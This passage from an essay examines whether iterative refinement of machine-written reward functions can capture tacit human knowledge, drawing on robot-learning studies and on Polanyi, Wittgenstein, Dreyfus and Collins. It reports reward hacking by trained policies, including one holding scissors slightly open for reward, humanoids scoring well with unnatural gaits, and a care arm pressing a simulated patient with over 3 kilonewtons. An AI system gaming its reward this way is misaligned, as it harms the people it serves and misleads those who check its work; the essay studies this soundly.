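| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Assistax (caring for a patient) | 70 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

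The correlations for the care tasks and the humanoid tasks are low for opposite reasons. Raters scored the care tasks more generously than the benchmark did, because the camera was often too far away for them to see whether the tool was touching the patient. They scored the humanoid tasks more harshly, because the reference reward gives credit for upright forward movement that they did not regard as walking.

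Nine of the 67 humanoid policies earned more than 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. But 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings for humanoids were the lowest possible, so the high-scoring policies were no stranger than the rest. They did not need a natural gait to score well. The researchers confirmed this by scripting two policies that earned comparable rewards, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. They suspect that the gap between score and naturalness will widen as models get better at writing reward code, unless naturalness becomes part of the objective or the feedback.

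One of the care tasks is scratching an itch on a patient's arm. A policy that had earned at least 75 per cent of the reference reward at one point pressed on the simulated arm with a force of more than 3 kilonewtons. That is about the weight of 300 kilograms, and 1,500 times the 2-newton limit that the engineers in the invented example settled on. The reference reward has terms for contact force, but they did not prevent this. The researchers cite a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside people, which lists limits for contact with the body, as evidence that such a force would cause severe pain. The policy also did badly on a separate reward for human preferences that comes with the simulator. People had therefore already written down the missing requirements, but the loop had not used them.

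A vision-language model watching the same clip could not have measured the force either. In BIRD, such a judge receives 20 still frames from each run. Its ratings differed most from the benchmark scores on the best policies, where its average error was about 0.42, compared with 0.23 for the human raters, so the signal may weaken as the policies improve. On the humanoid tasks, however, some disagreement with the benchmark would reflect good judgment. The model also rated clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, which the researchers discovered only by looking at the clips.

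### How often training exploits a generated reward

Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Reward World Models*, counted a different kind of failure in rewards that Eureka and another system, URDP, had generated for 20 tasks with simulated hands. In one task the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the language model made how far open the scissors were one component of the reward. The policy held them slightly open and collected reward without finishing the task.

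Yang and colleagues call this *specification gaming*, another name for reward hacking. They found it in 10.4 per cent of Eureka's rewards and 4.7 per cent of URDP's. More of the rewards, 21.2 per cent of Eureka's and 12.6 per cent of URDP's, gave so little useful guidance that both the reward and the success rate stayed near zero. Yang and colleagues propose an alternative to both systems that needs no repeated trials, so they had some interest in finding failures, although URDP appears to be earlier work by some of them.

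A refinement loop handles such failures well. Yang and colleagues count a reward as gamed when the agent earns a high reward but fails the task. Eureka ranks candidates by success, so it will tend to discard these rewards. At a rate of 10.4 per cent, a batch of 16 candidates would contain one or two gamed rewards on average, leaving plenty of others to choose from.

The count also excludes failures that a success score cannot detect. A humanoid that throws a package to the right place counts as a success, as does an arm that reaches the itch but presses far too hard. The 10.4 per cent figure is therefore not an estimate of how often generated rewards lead to behaviour that people would reject.

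### Which condition each failure breaks

The conditions of exposure, recognition, expression and stability help to sort these cases.

| Failure | Condition that fails | What a repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| A policy holds the scissors slightly open | None, if the loop ranks by success | Another candidate |
| The Ant lies down the wrong way up | None, once a user watches | A short comment |
| A humanoid throws the package | Recognition, because the score accepts a throw | A judge that checks the written instruction |
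| An arm presses with 3 kilonewtons | Recognition, because video does not show force | A force reading and a published limit |
| Raters cannot see whether a tool touches the patient | Recognition | A closer camera or a contact sensor |
| A humanoid hops backwards | Recognition by the score, and perhaps expression | A measure of natural walking |
| Raters disagree about naturalness | Possibly stability | A decision about whose standard counts |

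Exposure is absent from the table because a failure that never occurred in a trial leaves nothing to list.

Most of these cases can be explained without strongly tacit knowledge, because somebody could state the missing requirement in a sentence, and in some cases already had.

Natural walking is harder to specify. The raters immediately noticed when the humanoid's gait was unnatural and were highly confident in every naturalness rating they gave it, but recognising a bad gait is easier than writing a formula for a good one. Much of what people know about walking is somatic, so recordings of people walking, or enough human choices between clips, might supply the standard, as with the feel of a good scratch.

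The raters were less sure what counts as natural when a robot feeds a patient or brushes her teeth, and gave only 47 per cent of their naturalness ratings on the care tasks with high confidence. Collins would call good bedside manners collective tacit knowledge, and the raters' uncertainty might be a sign of that. It might equally come from watching a small simulated arm from too far away, and two raters with 17 clips in common are too small a sample to show which explanation is right.

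## Whether some knowledge escapes every sequence of corrections

A critic who holds the strong version of the objection to formal objectives applies the permanent reading of Polanyi's slogan to a refinement loop. This critic thinks at least one requirement would stay out of reach however many corrections people made, even if more raters or a closer camera might settle others, such as what good manners require of a robot at the bedside. A long history of corrections supports the temporary reading but is weak evidence for the permanent one, because it contains only failures that somebody later corrected. The permanent reading needs its own argument, and Ludwig Wittgenstein, Hubert Dreyfus and Harry Collins have each inspired one.

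### Corrections that need interpreting

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue a series by adding 2. He continues it correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher objects, he says he was going on in the same way. He has understood the instruction as we would understand "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, and so on", and every example she gave him fits that reading. She can explain further, but he may take the explanation in an unexpected way too.

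Corrections to the scratching arm can have the same problem. The engineers write "pause when a visitor comes in", and someone asks whether a cleaner is a visitor. They add that a visitor is anyone who does not work on the ward, but this does not settle whether a student nurse on her first day is a visitor. If every clause needs another clause to interpret it, the expression condition fails, because the engineers' words do not determine what counts as obeying them.

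Wittgenstein thought that people can follow rules. He argued that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they do once they have been trained in a practice. A program does not need to interpret its rules either. A line of code that compares the measured force with 2 newtons gives a definite result for every reading. In a case that nobody has tried, that result may not be the one the nurse would have wanted, but a trial can show whether it is.

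However, any finite set of trials will fit more than one rule. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of a network that correctly sorts pictures of cats and dogs. The network might be relying on pointed ears or on slit pupils, and only an unusual animal, such as a dog with floppy ears and slit pupils, would show which. One more case can eliminate any particular rival rule, but others will always remain.

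The same is true of the nurse. Her training was finite, and her colleagues cannot prove from her record that she will go on as they would, yet the ward functions. A critic who wants to turn the argument against machines in particular has to explain why trained people go on alike and trained machines do not. Collins starts from the usual explanation, that people share a way of life. He says that his first work on the laser builders drew on Wittgenstein's "forms of life", by way of Thomas Kuhn's idea of a scientific paradigm. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that Collins misunderstood what Wittgenstein said about rules, but even if he did, his argument can stand without Wittgenstein's authority.

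### Exceptions that never end

Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* appeared in 1972, argued that people see what is relevant because they are already involved in a situation. He denied that the background they rely on is a long list of facts. A list would need rules for deciding which facts matter in which situation, and those rules would hold only if other things were equal.

The arm should stop when the patient says "stop", but not when she says "don't stop", when an actor says the word on television, or when she tells her daughter to stop worrying. The engineers can write each exception after it comes up. If Dreyfus is right, they will never finish, because what counts as a request depends on what is going on in the room. The exposure condition fails first, since there is always an exception that has not happened yet. If the background does not consist of facts, expression fails as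 well.

Even if the list of exceptions is endless, correcting them one by one can leave very few errors. Suppose the most common exception accounts for half of all exceptional cases, the next for a quarter, and so on, and the engineers correct them in that order. After ten corrections, less than 0.1 per cent of exceptional cases remain uncorrected. If the frequencies fall more slowly, in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the share left after n corrections is roughly 0.6/n, which is 6 per cent after ten corrections and 0.6 per cent after a hundred. The risk to the patient depends on how quickly the exceptions become rare and how much harm the rare ones do, and Dreyfus's argument does not establish either.

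Dreyfus's record as a forecaster is mixed. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls his prediction that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. Dreyfus thought that grandmasters see the board as a whole, whereas a program could only search a tree of moves that grows exponentially. Collins thinks Dreyfus was less wrong than he appears because, to everyone's surprise, programs needed to look only a little further ahead to win nearly every time. Chess tests only Dreyfus's view of how experts play, since a program can verify checkmate, the game's standard of success.

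*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues, 2026) describes a different obstacle, knowledge that ceases to exist when someone states it. Polanyi's example was a pianist who falters when she attends to her fingers. The paper's example is a computer memory called VaCoAl, in which stored records can collide. If the system tolerates collisions, a confidence score emerges that ranks direct paths through the records above roundabout ones. Repairing every collision makes the paths fully explicit, so a user can trace each step exactly, but it erases this ranking.

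Chuma and colleagues show this for one design, and two of the four researchers work for the company that sells a version of it. A pianist's judgement may or may not work the same way. Even if it does, in a refinement loop she can listen to two performances and choose one, which leaves her skill intact because she doesn't have to watch her fingers.

### A standard that belongs to a society

A baker has to decide how flat, dark or lopsided a loaf can be before it goes in the bin. Collins thinks this is the part of a master baker's work that machines cannot take over, because it draws on collective tacit knowledge.

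Bakeries can write down tolerances, such as a weight of 800 grams, give or take 20, and a crust no darker than a colour card, but these come from somebody who knows what customers will accept. If shoppers begin to take a cracked, uneven crust as a sign of hand baking, the loaves that would sell for the highest price will fail the specification, even though the loaves have not changed.

Collins has a pair of terms for the underlying difference, which he uses again with the computer scientist Simon Thorne in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026). They call a salute *mimeomorphic* because anyone can reproduce it by repeating the same movement. A greeting is *polimorphic*, meaning that it has to vary with the company and the occasion, and the same gesture in the wrong place may come across as a joke, an insult or a sign of madness. Asking permission is like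 greeting, so an arm that says "May I touch your forearm?" in the same tone forty times a day satisfies the written requirement but still behaves badly.

Scientific judgement provides a real case. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that radically criticised the standard type of detector. One replied, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they all declined to pursue it. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons, seven of which came from the physicists. For example, the physicists had never heard of the journal or the author, and the same few people kept citing one another. A program could count such citations, but Collins and Thorne doubt that anyone knows where to set the limit, and point out that their own paper, which cites Collins heavily, might exceed it. Physicists did give a hearing to Joe Weber's claims about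 the sensitivity of his detectors, though those claims were also far from orthodox.

The example supports the strong claim less than they suggest. The physicists were supposedly drawing on knowledge that nobody can state, yet they gave seven reasons, several of which a program could check. A filter built from those reasons would presumably reject most of what the physicists rejected. It would be weakest on future cases like Weber's, where members of the field know to make an exception.

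Collins's argument suggests that tacit knowledge may be unstable as well as hard to express. Knowledge Problem (2010), an economics blog, quotes a similar passage about riding a bicycle in traffic. According to the passage, the unspoken conventions vary "from place to place, time to time, culture to culture", and nobody can describe them from moment to moment. An individual can only borrow such knowledge, it adds, as a speaker borrows a language that all its speakers develop together.

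When Collins says that collective knowledge is inexplicable as far as we can foresee, he means that "we won't get there by incremental steps from what we know now". He is talking about a scientific explanation of the social, not about refinement loops, though these also consist of incremental steps. He compares the social to gravity in Newton's time, when people could observe its effects without knowing what it was, and he does not claim to have proved that no explanation will come. A refinement loop does not depend on such an explanation, but it does depend on members of the society recognising a bad loaf, which on his account they can do.

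Change in the standard is also more likely to produce a delay than a permanent gap. If some custom on the ward changes every 13 weeks, and the engineers take two weeks to notice and correct the arm, the arm will be out of date about 15 per cent of the time, but it will eventually be corrected for each change. Collins allows for this in his 2024 paper, where he writes that a frozen set of rules soon goes out of date "unless it is continually updated by humans".

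*The Rise of the Machine* (Lowney, 2026) discusses another of Collins's examples, a computer that cannot tell when somebody has misspelled a word on purpose. Collins accepts that a few extra lines of code might fix this. Lowney, who defends Polanyi's view, replies that such a fix reduces the matter to a rule only after a person has used social knowledge to see that the misspelling was right. Both points are correct. The code reproduces a person's judgement in cases of that kind, but it does not acquire the ability to make the next judgement. The strong claim is therefore most plausible for new cases that no person is there to judge.

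### What the strong claim would defeat

If at least one of these arguments succeeds, no finished specification can be relied on without judges in settings that are both open and changing. A robot arm sent to homes around the world, with a fixed reward function and no one to consult, would eventually do things that its users find wrong and that its designers could not have ruled out.

The claim is much less of a problem for iterative refinement where any of those conditions is absent. Some tasks are bounded, such as chess and, for the most part, interpreting a fixed group of blood tests. Within science, Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines should not contribute to what they call *hypernormal* science, such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so completely on their procedures that progress consists of solving set puzzles.

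Members of the community whose standard a specification is meant to capture can also keep revising it. It matters that the revisers are members. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to discuss their field with them, but by his own analysis he still could not make all their judgements, because he had never served an apprenticeship in physics. An engineer who has spent a month on the ward is in a weaker position than he was, so nurses and patients have to give the verdicts.

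Finally, an objective can leave some judgements to a person. The instruction "When someone enters the room, stop and wait for the patient to say 'go on'" doesn't need to include her standard for behaviour in front of visitors. Knowing when to ask is itself partly collective knowledge, but as long as the arm has somebody to ask, the designers can make it ask too often rather than too seldom, though this will annoy her.

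### The predictions about driving

Driving in traffic is a useful test because it combines bodily skill with social conventions, and because both Dreyfus and Collins made predictions about it. According to Lowney, Dreyfus claimed that computers could never drive cars, since driving relies on skills that nobody can put into the explicit instructions a computer needs. Collins thought they would never drive through traffic to a destination, because that takes social knowledge that no algorithm contains.

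Self-driving cars now do this. Waymo has carried members of the public in cars with no driver since 2020. Lowney asks whether the two men were wrong and answers "Not really". He thinks they identified real and irreducible skills but were mistaken to suppose that a machine's success would reduce those skills to mechanism. On his Polanyian account, even a steam engine is irreducible, because a complete physical description would not show whether it was working or broken.

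That defence preserves irreducibility by separating it from what machines can do, so it does not help a critic of formal objectives, who argues about what machines will fail to do. If a machine can perform an irreducible skill acceptably, the skill's irreducibility is no obstacle to an engineer.

Both claims failed as forecasts. Dreyfus's rested on the false premise that a computer needs explicit instructions, when neural networks can learn from examples. Collins's failed less completely. Waymo's cars work in areas that the company has mapped in advance, they can ask remote staff for guidance in confusing situations, and engineers keep revising the software. The strong claim does not rule out a service with these limits, revisions and human help. A harder test would be to take a car trained in Phoenix, stop all updates and remote help, and see how it copes with traffic in Naples or Mumbai.

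### Whether a language model supplies the background

A nurse told to "scratch gently" supplies what the words leave out. A reward function cannot do this, but a language model might. If engineers have a language model judge each run of the robot arm against the instruction "scratch her arm considerately", the objective can draw on much that people have written about consideration but nobody on the project has stated. This would answer much of Dreyfus's argument if the model really has the background and does not merely repeat phrases associated with it.

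In his 2024 paper, Collins grants that language models come much closer to human socialisation than programs with hand-written rules did, but he has reservations about how they learn. A child first acquires speech and a sense of truth in a small group of people it trusts and reads later, whereas a model is trained from the start on internet text, which mixes every opinion together. When Collins asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books as his. One had a mistake in its title and the wrong date, one apparently did not exist, and two had titles that were altered versions of other people's.

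Developers then correct the model with human feedback, which he calls retrospective socialisation. He sees it as a return to the older method of putting knowledge in by hand. This is hardly a criticism of iterative refinement, which means correcting a system after it has gone wrong.

In a later paper, Collins and Thorne test models directly with the Monty Hall problem. A contestant chooses one of three boxes, knowing that one contains a car and the others contain goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another box to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In late April 2025, Collins and Thorne gave 20 models a version in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. A survivor who wants to eat should keep the first box, which contains a goat two times in three. All 20 models recommended switching, and none considered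 that a survivor might prefer the goat.

They put the same question to people and received 14 replies. They discarded two that gave no explanation and two whose writers got caught up in disputing the standard solution. The remaining ten all raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car.

A gap of ten to nothing is striking, but the comparison was small and uneven. The people heard the original problem and its solution first. Six of the 20 models were versions of ChatGPT and four were versions of Gemini, so the models were far from independent. Failure on a single riddle may also reflect trouble with famous riddles more than a lack of social knowledge. Collins and Thorne describe how a model can give a well-known answer even when it doesn't fit the question. When someone asked GPT-4o about a cat that was already dead when it went into Schrödinger's box, the model put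 the chance of finding it alive at 50 per cent.

Collins and Thorne attribute later improvement to changes in what people write. In 2023, Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a Monty Hall problem with glass doors, and it still advised switching, although the contestant could see the car. Later versions answered correctly. Collins and Thorne suppose that the models had absorbed discussions of Fraser's example, or that developers had intervened. But Collins also tried closed doors and goats that defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT handled this perfectly. The paper says that how it did so "remains a puzzle". Unless somebody had already published that variant, the result counts against Collins and Thorne's explanation.

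They also expect models to solve the apocalypse version within a year or two of publication, because people will have discussed it. A current model's success on the same puzzle would therefore prove little, and their theory could fit either result. A fair repetition would use unpublished puzzles, give people and models the same preparation, and count every reply. It would also need current models, since those in the original test date from the spring of 2025 or earlier.

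More recent results contradict Collins and Thorne's broader statement that language models fail as soon as they face new kinds of question. Chuma and colleagues cite a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, which came out of work with the AI model Fable in July 2026. The written record could not have contained the answer, but a brief calculation shows whether it is right. Collins and Thorne expect machines to add knowledge in fields that are close to hypernormal, so this result leaves their narrower claim about social judgement untouched. Chuma and colleagues also argue that a system that searches for proofs and has a program check them can improve within its test but not beyond it. Eureka's search was limited in the same way, since it could not bring out a requirement that its fitness score omitted.

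*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) comes closer to everyday judgement. GPT-4o replied to students' mistakes using tacit knowledge that experts had put into words, tacit knowledge that a language model had drawn out, or neither. In two of the three versions that used a model's account, GPT-4o's replies were significantly better than the experts' own. The paper concludes that knowledge drawn out by a model can also lead to better replies than knowledge that experts articulated. If so, a model was able to put into words some of what these experts failed to articulate. But GPT-4o may simply work better from notes written by a language model. Either way, the knowledge concerned how to teach, so the result provides little evidence about conventions that change from one ward to the next.

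Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it, which requires more than behaving as if one had a rule but less than storing the rule explicitly. Davies's main requirement is *causal systematicity*. If a model answers many differently worded questions about the Eiffel Tower, one internal component should be responsible for all the answers, rather than a separate memory for each sentence.

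Budding's evidence comes from Kevin Meng and co-workers, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The change carried over to paraphrases and did not affect most unrelated facts. In Budding's example, a model edited to place the tower in Berlin also gives directions to it that pass the Brandenburg Gate. If the model had only memorised sentences, the edit would have changed only one of them.

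Budding calls this evidence preliminary. The edits were made to GPT-J, an early model, and did not always generalise. Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well, which casts doubt on whether Meng's method had located the fact. Budding also had to relax another of Davies's requirements, that all inputs with the same meaning share an identical internal feature, and accept similar features instead.

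She and Collins do not really contradict each other, because they mean different things by tacit knowledge. She means a structure in one system that causes its behaviour, and such a structure could encode a custom that died out years ago. Collins means knowledge that belongs to a society, so having it requires keeping up with that society. A model could therefore have a robust internal representation of considerate care and still be wrong about what this patient's family considers polite this year.

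Collins's own theory nevertheless leaves room for machines to keep up. He holds that "language contains practice", so someone immersed enough in a group's talk can pass for a member. He and his colleagues test this with *imitation games*, in which members of a group question a real member and a pretender and try to tell them apart. He and Thorne can imagine a language model placed among physicists and learning from their conversation. They add that it would need a structured introduction like a human apprentice's, and they worry about who would control what it absorbed.

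For now, a language model probably supplies much of the background that is widely shared and written down, including the fact that "don't stop" is not a request to stop. It is less likely to supply the expectations that people on one ward only ever say aloud. The engineers can add some of these and correct the model's errors, so the model expands what a loop can express, but the loop is still needed. The engineers would also have to watch for a new kind of reward hacking, because an arm trained on the model's judgments will tend to exploit its misjudgments.

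### Telling a remainder from an unfinished loop

A refinement loop that is unfinished and one that has reached its limit both keep producing failures. To tell them apart, someone has to compare how much the system disagrees with people to how much people disagree with one another, and check whether those people have changed their minds.

In this invented example, two nurses judging the same new run of the arm disagree 8 per cent of the time. A nurse who sees a run again the next day reverses her verdict 5 per cent of the time. The middle columns give the share of new runs on which the specification and a nurse disagree.

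| What is happening | After 100 corrections | After 400 | After 1,600 | Nurses' verdicts reversed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The loop is unfinished | 30% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| The standard is moving | 30% | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| There may be a remainder | 30% | 20% | 20% | 5% |

In the first row, the specification's disagreement with the nurses is approaching the level of their disagreement with one another, and more corrections will probably help. In the second, the nurses' judgments are changing while the corrections are being made. Only the third row suggests that some knowledge escapes correction, because the nurses agree with one another and with their own earlier judgments about something the specification still fails to capture.

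Even then, there are more ordinary explanations, such as a missing sensor on the arm. To check for this, the engineers can show a second group of nurses only the recordings that the arm receives. If these nurses also disagree with the nurses at the bedside 20 per cent of the time, the missing information never reached the arm. If they disagree only 8 per cent of the time, the information was in the recordings, and the problem is in the specification's language or in the program that learns from the corrections. The engineers can then try a richer language or a better program. If the plateau remains after they have tried every method they know, that would support Collins's claim, which is about the foreseeable future. It would not show that no method will ever work.

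The strong claim is easier to refute than to confirm. The engineers could freeze the specification, stop all corrections, and send the arm to wards it has never visited. After a few years of changing customs, local nurses would judge actions chosen in new situations by either the arm or a colleague, without knowing which. If they disagreed with the arm no more often than with each other, a finished specification would have kept up with an open and changing setting, at least for this task. If the arm did well on its old ward but badly on the new ones, while a nurse who transferred at the same time had learned the local customs within weeks, the result would match what Collins's theory predicts.
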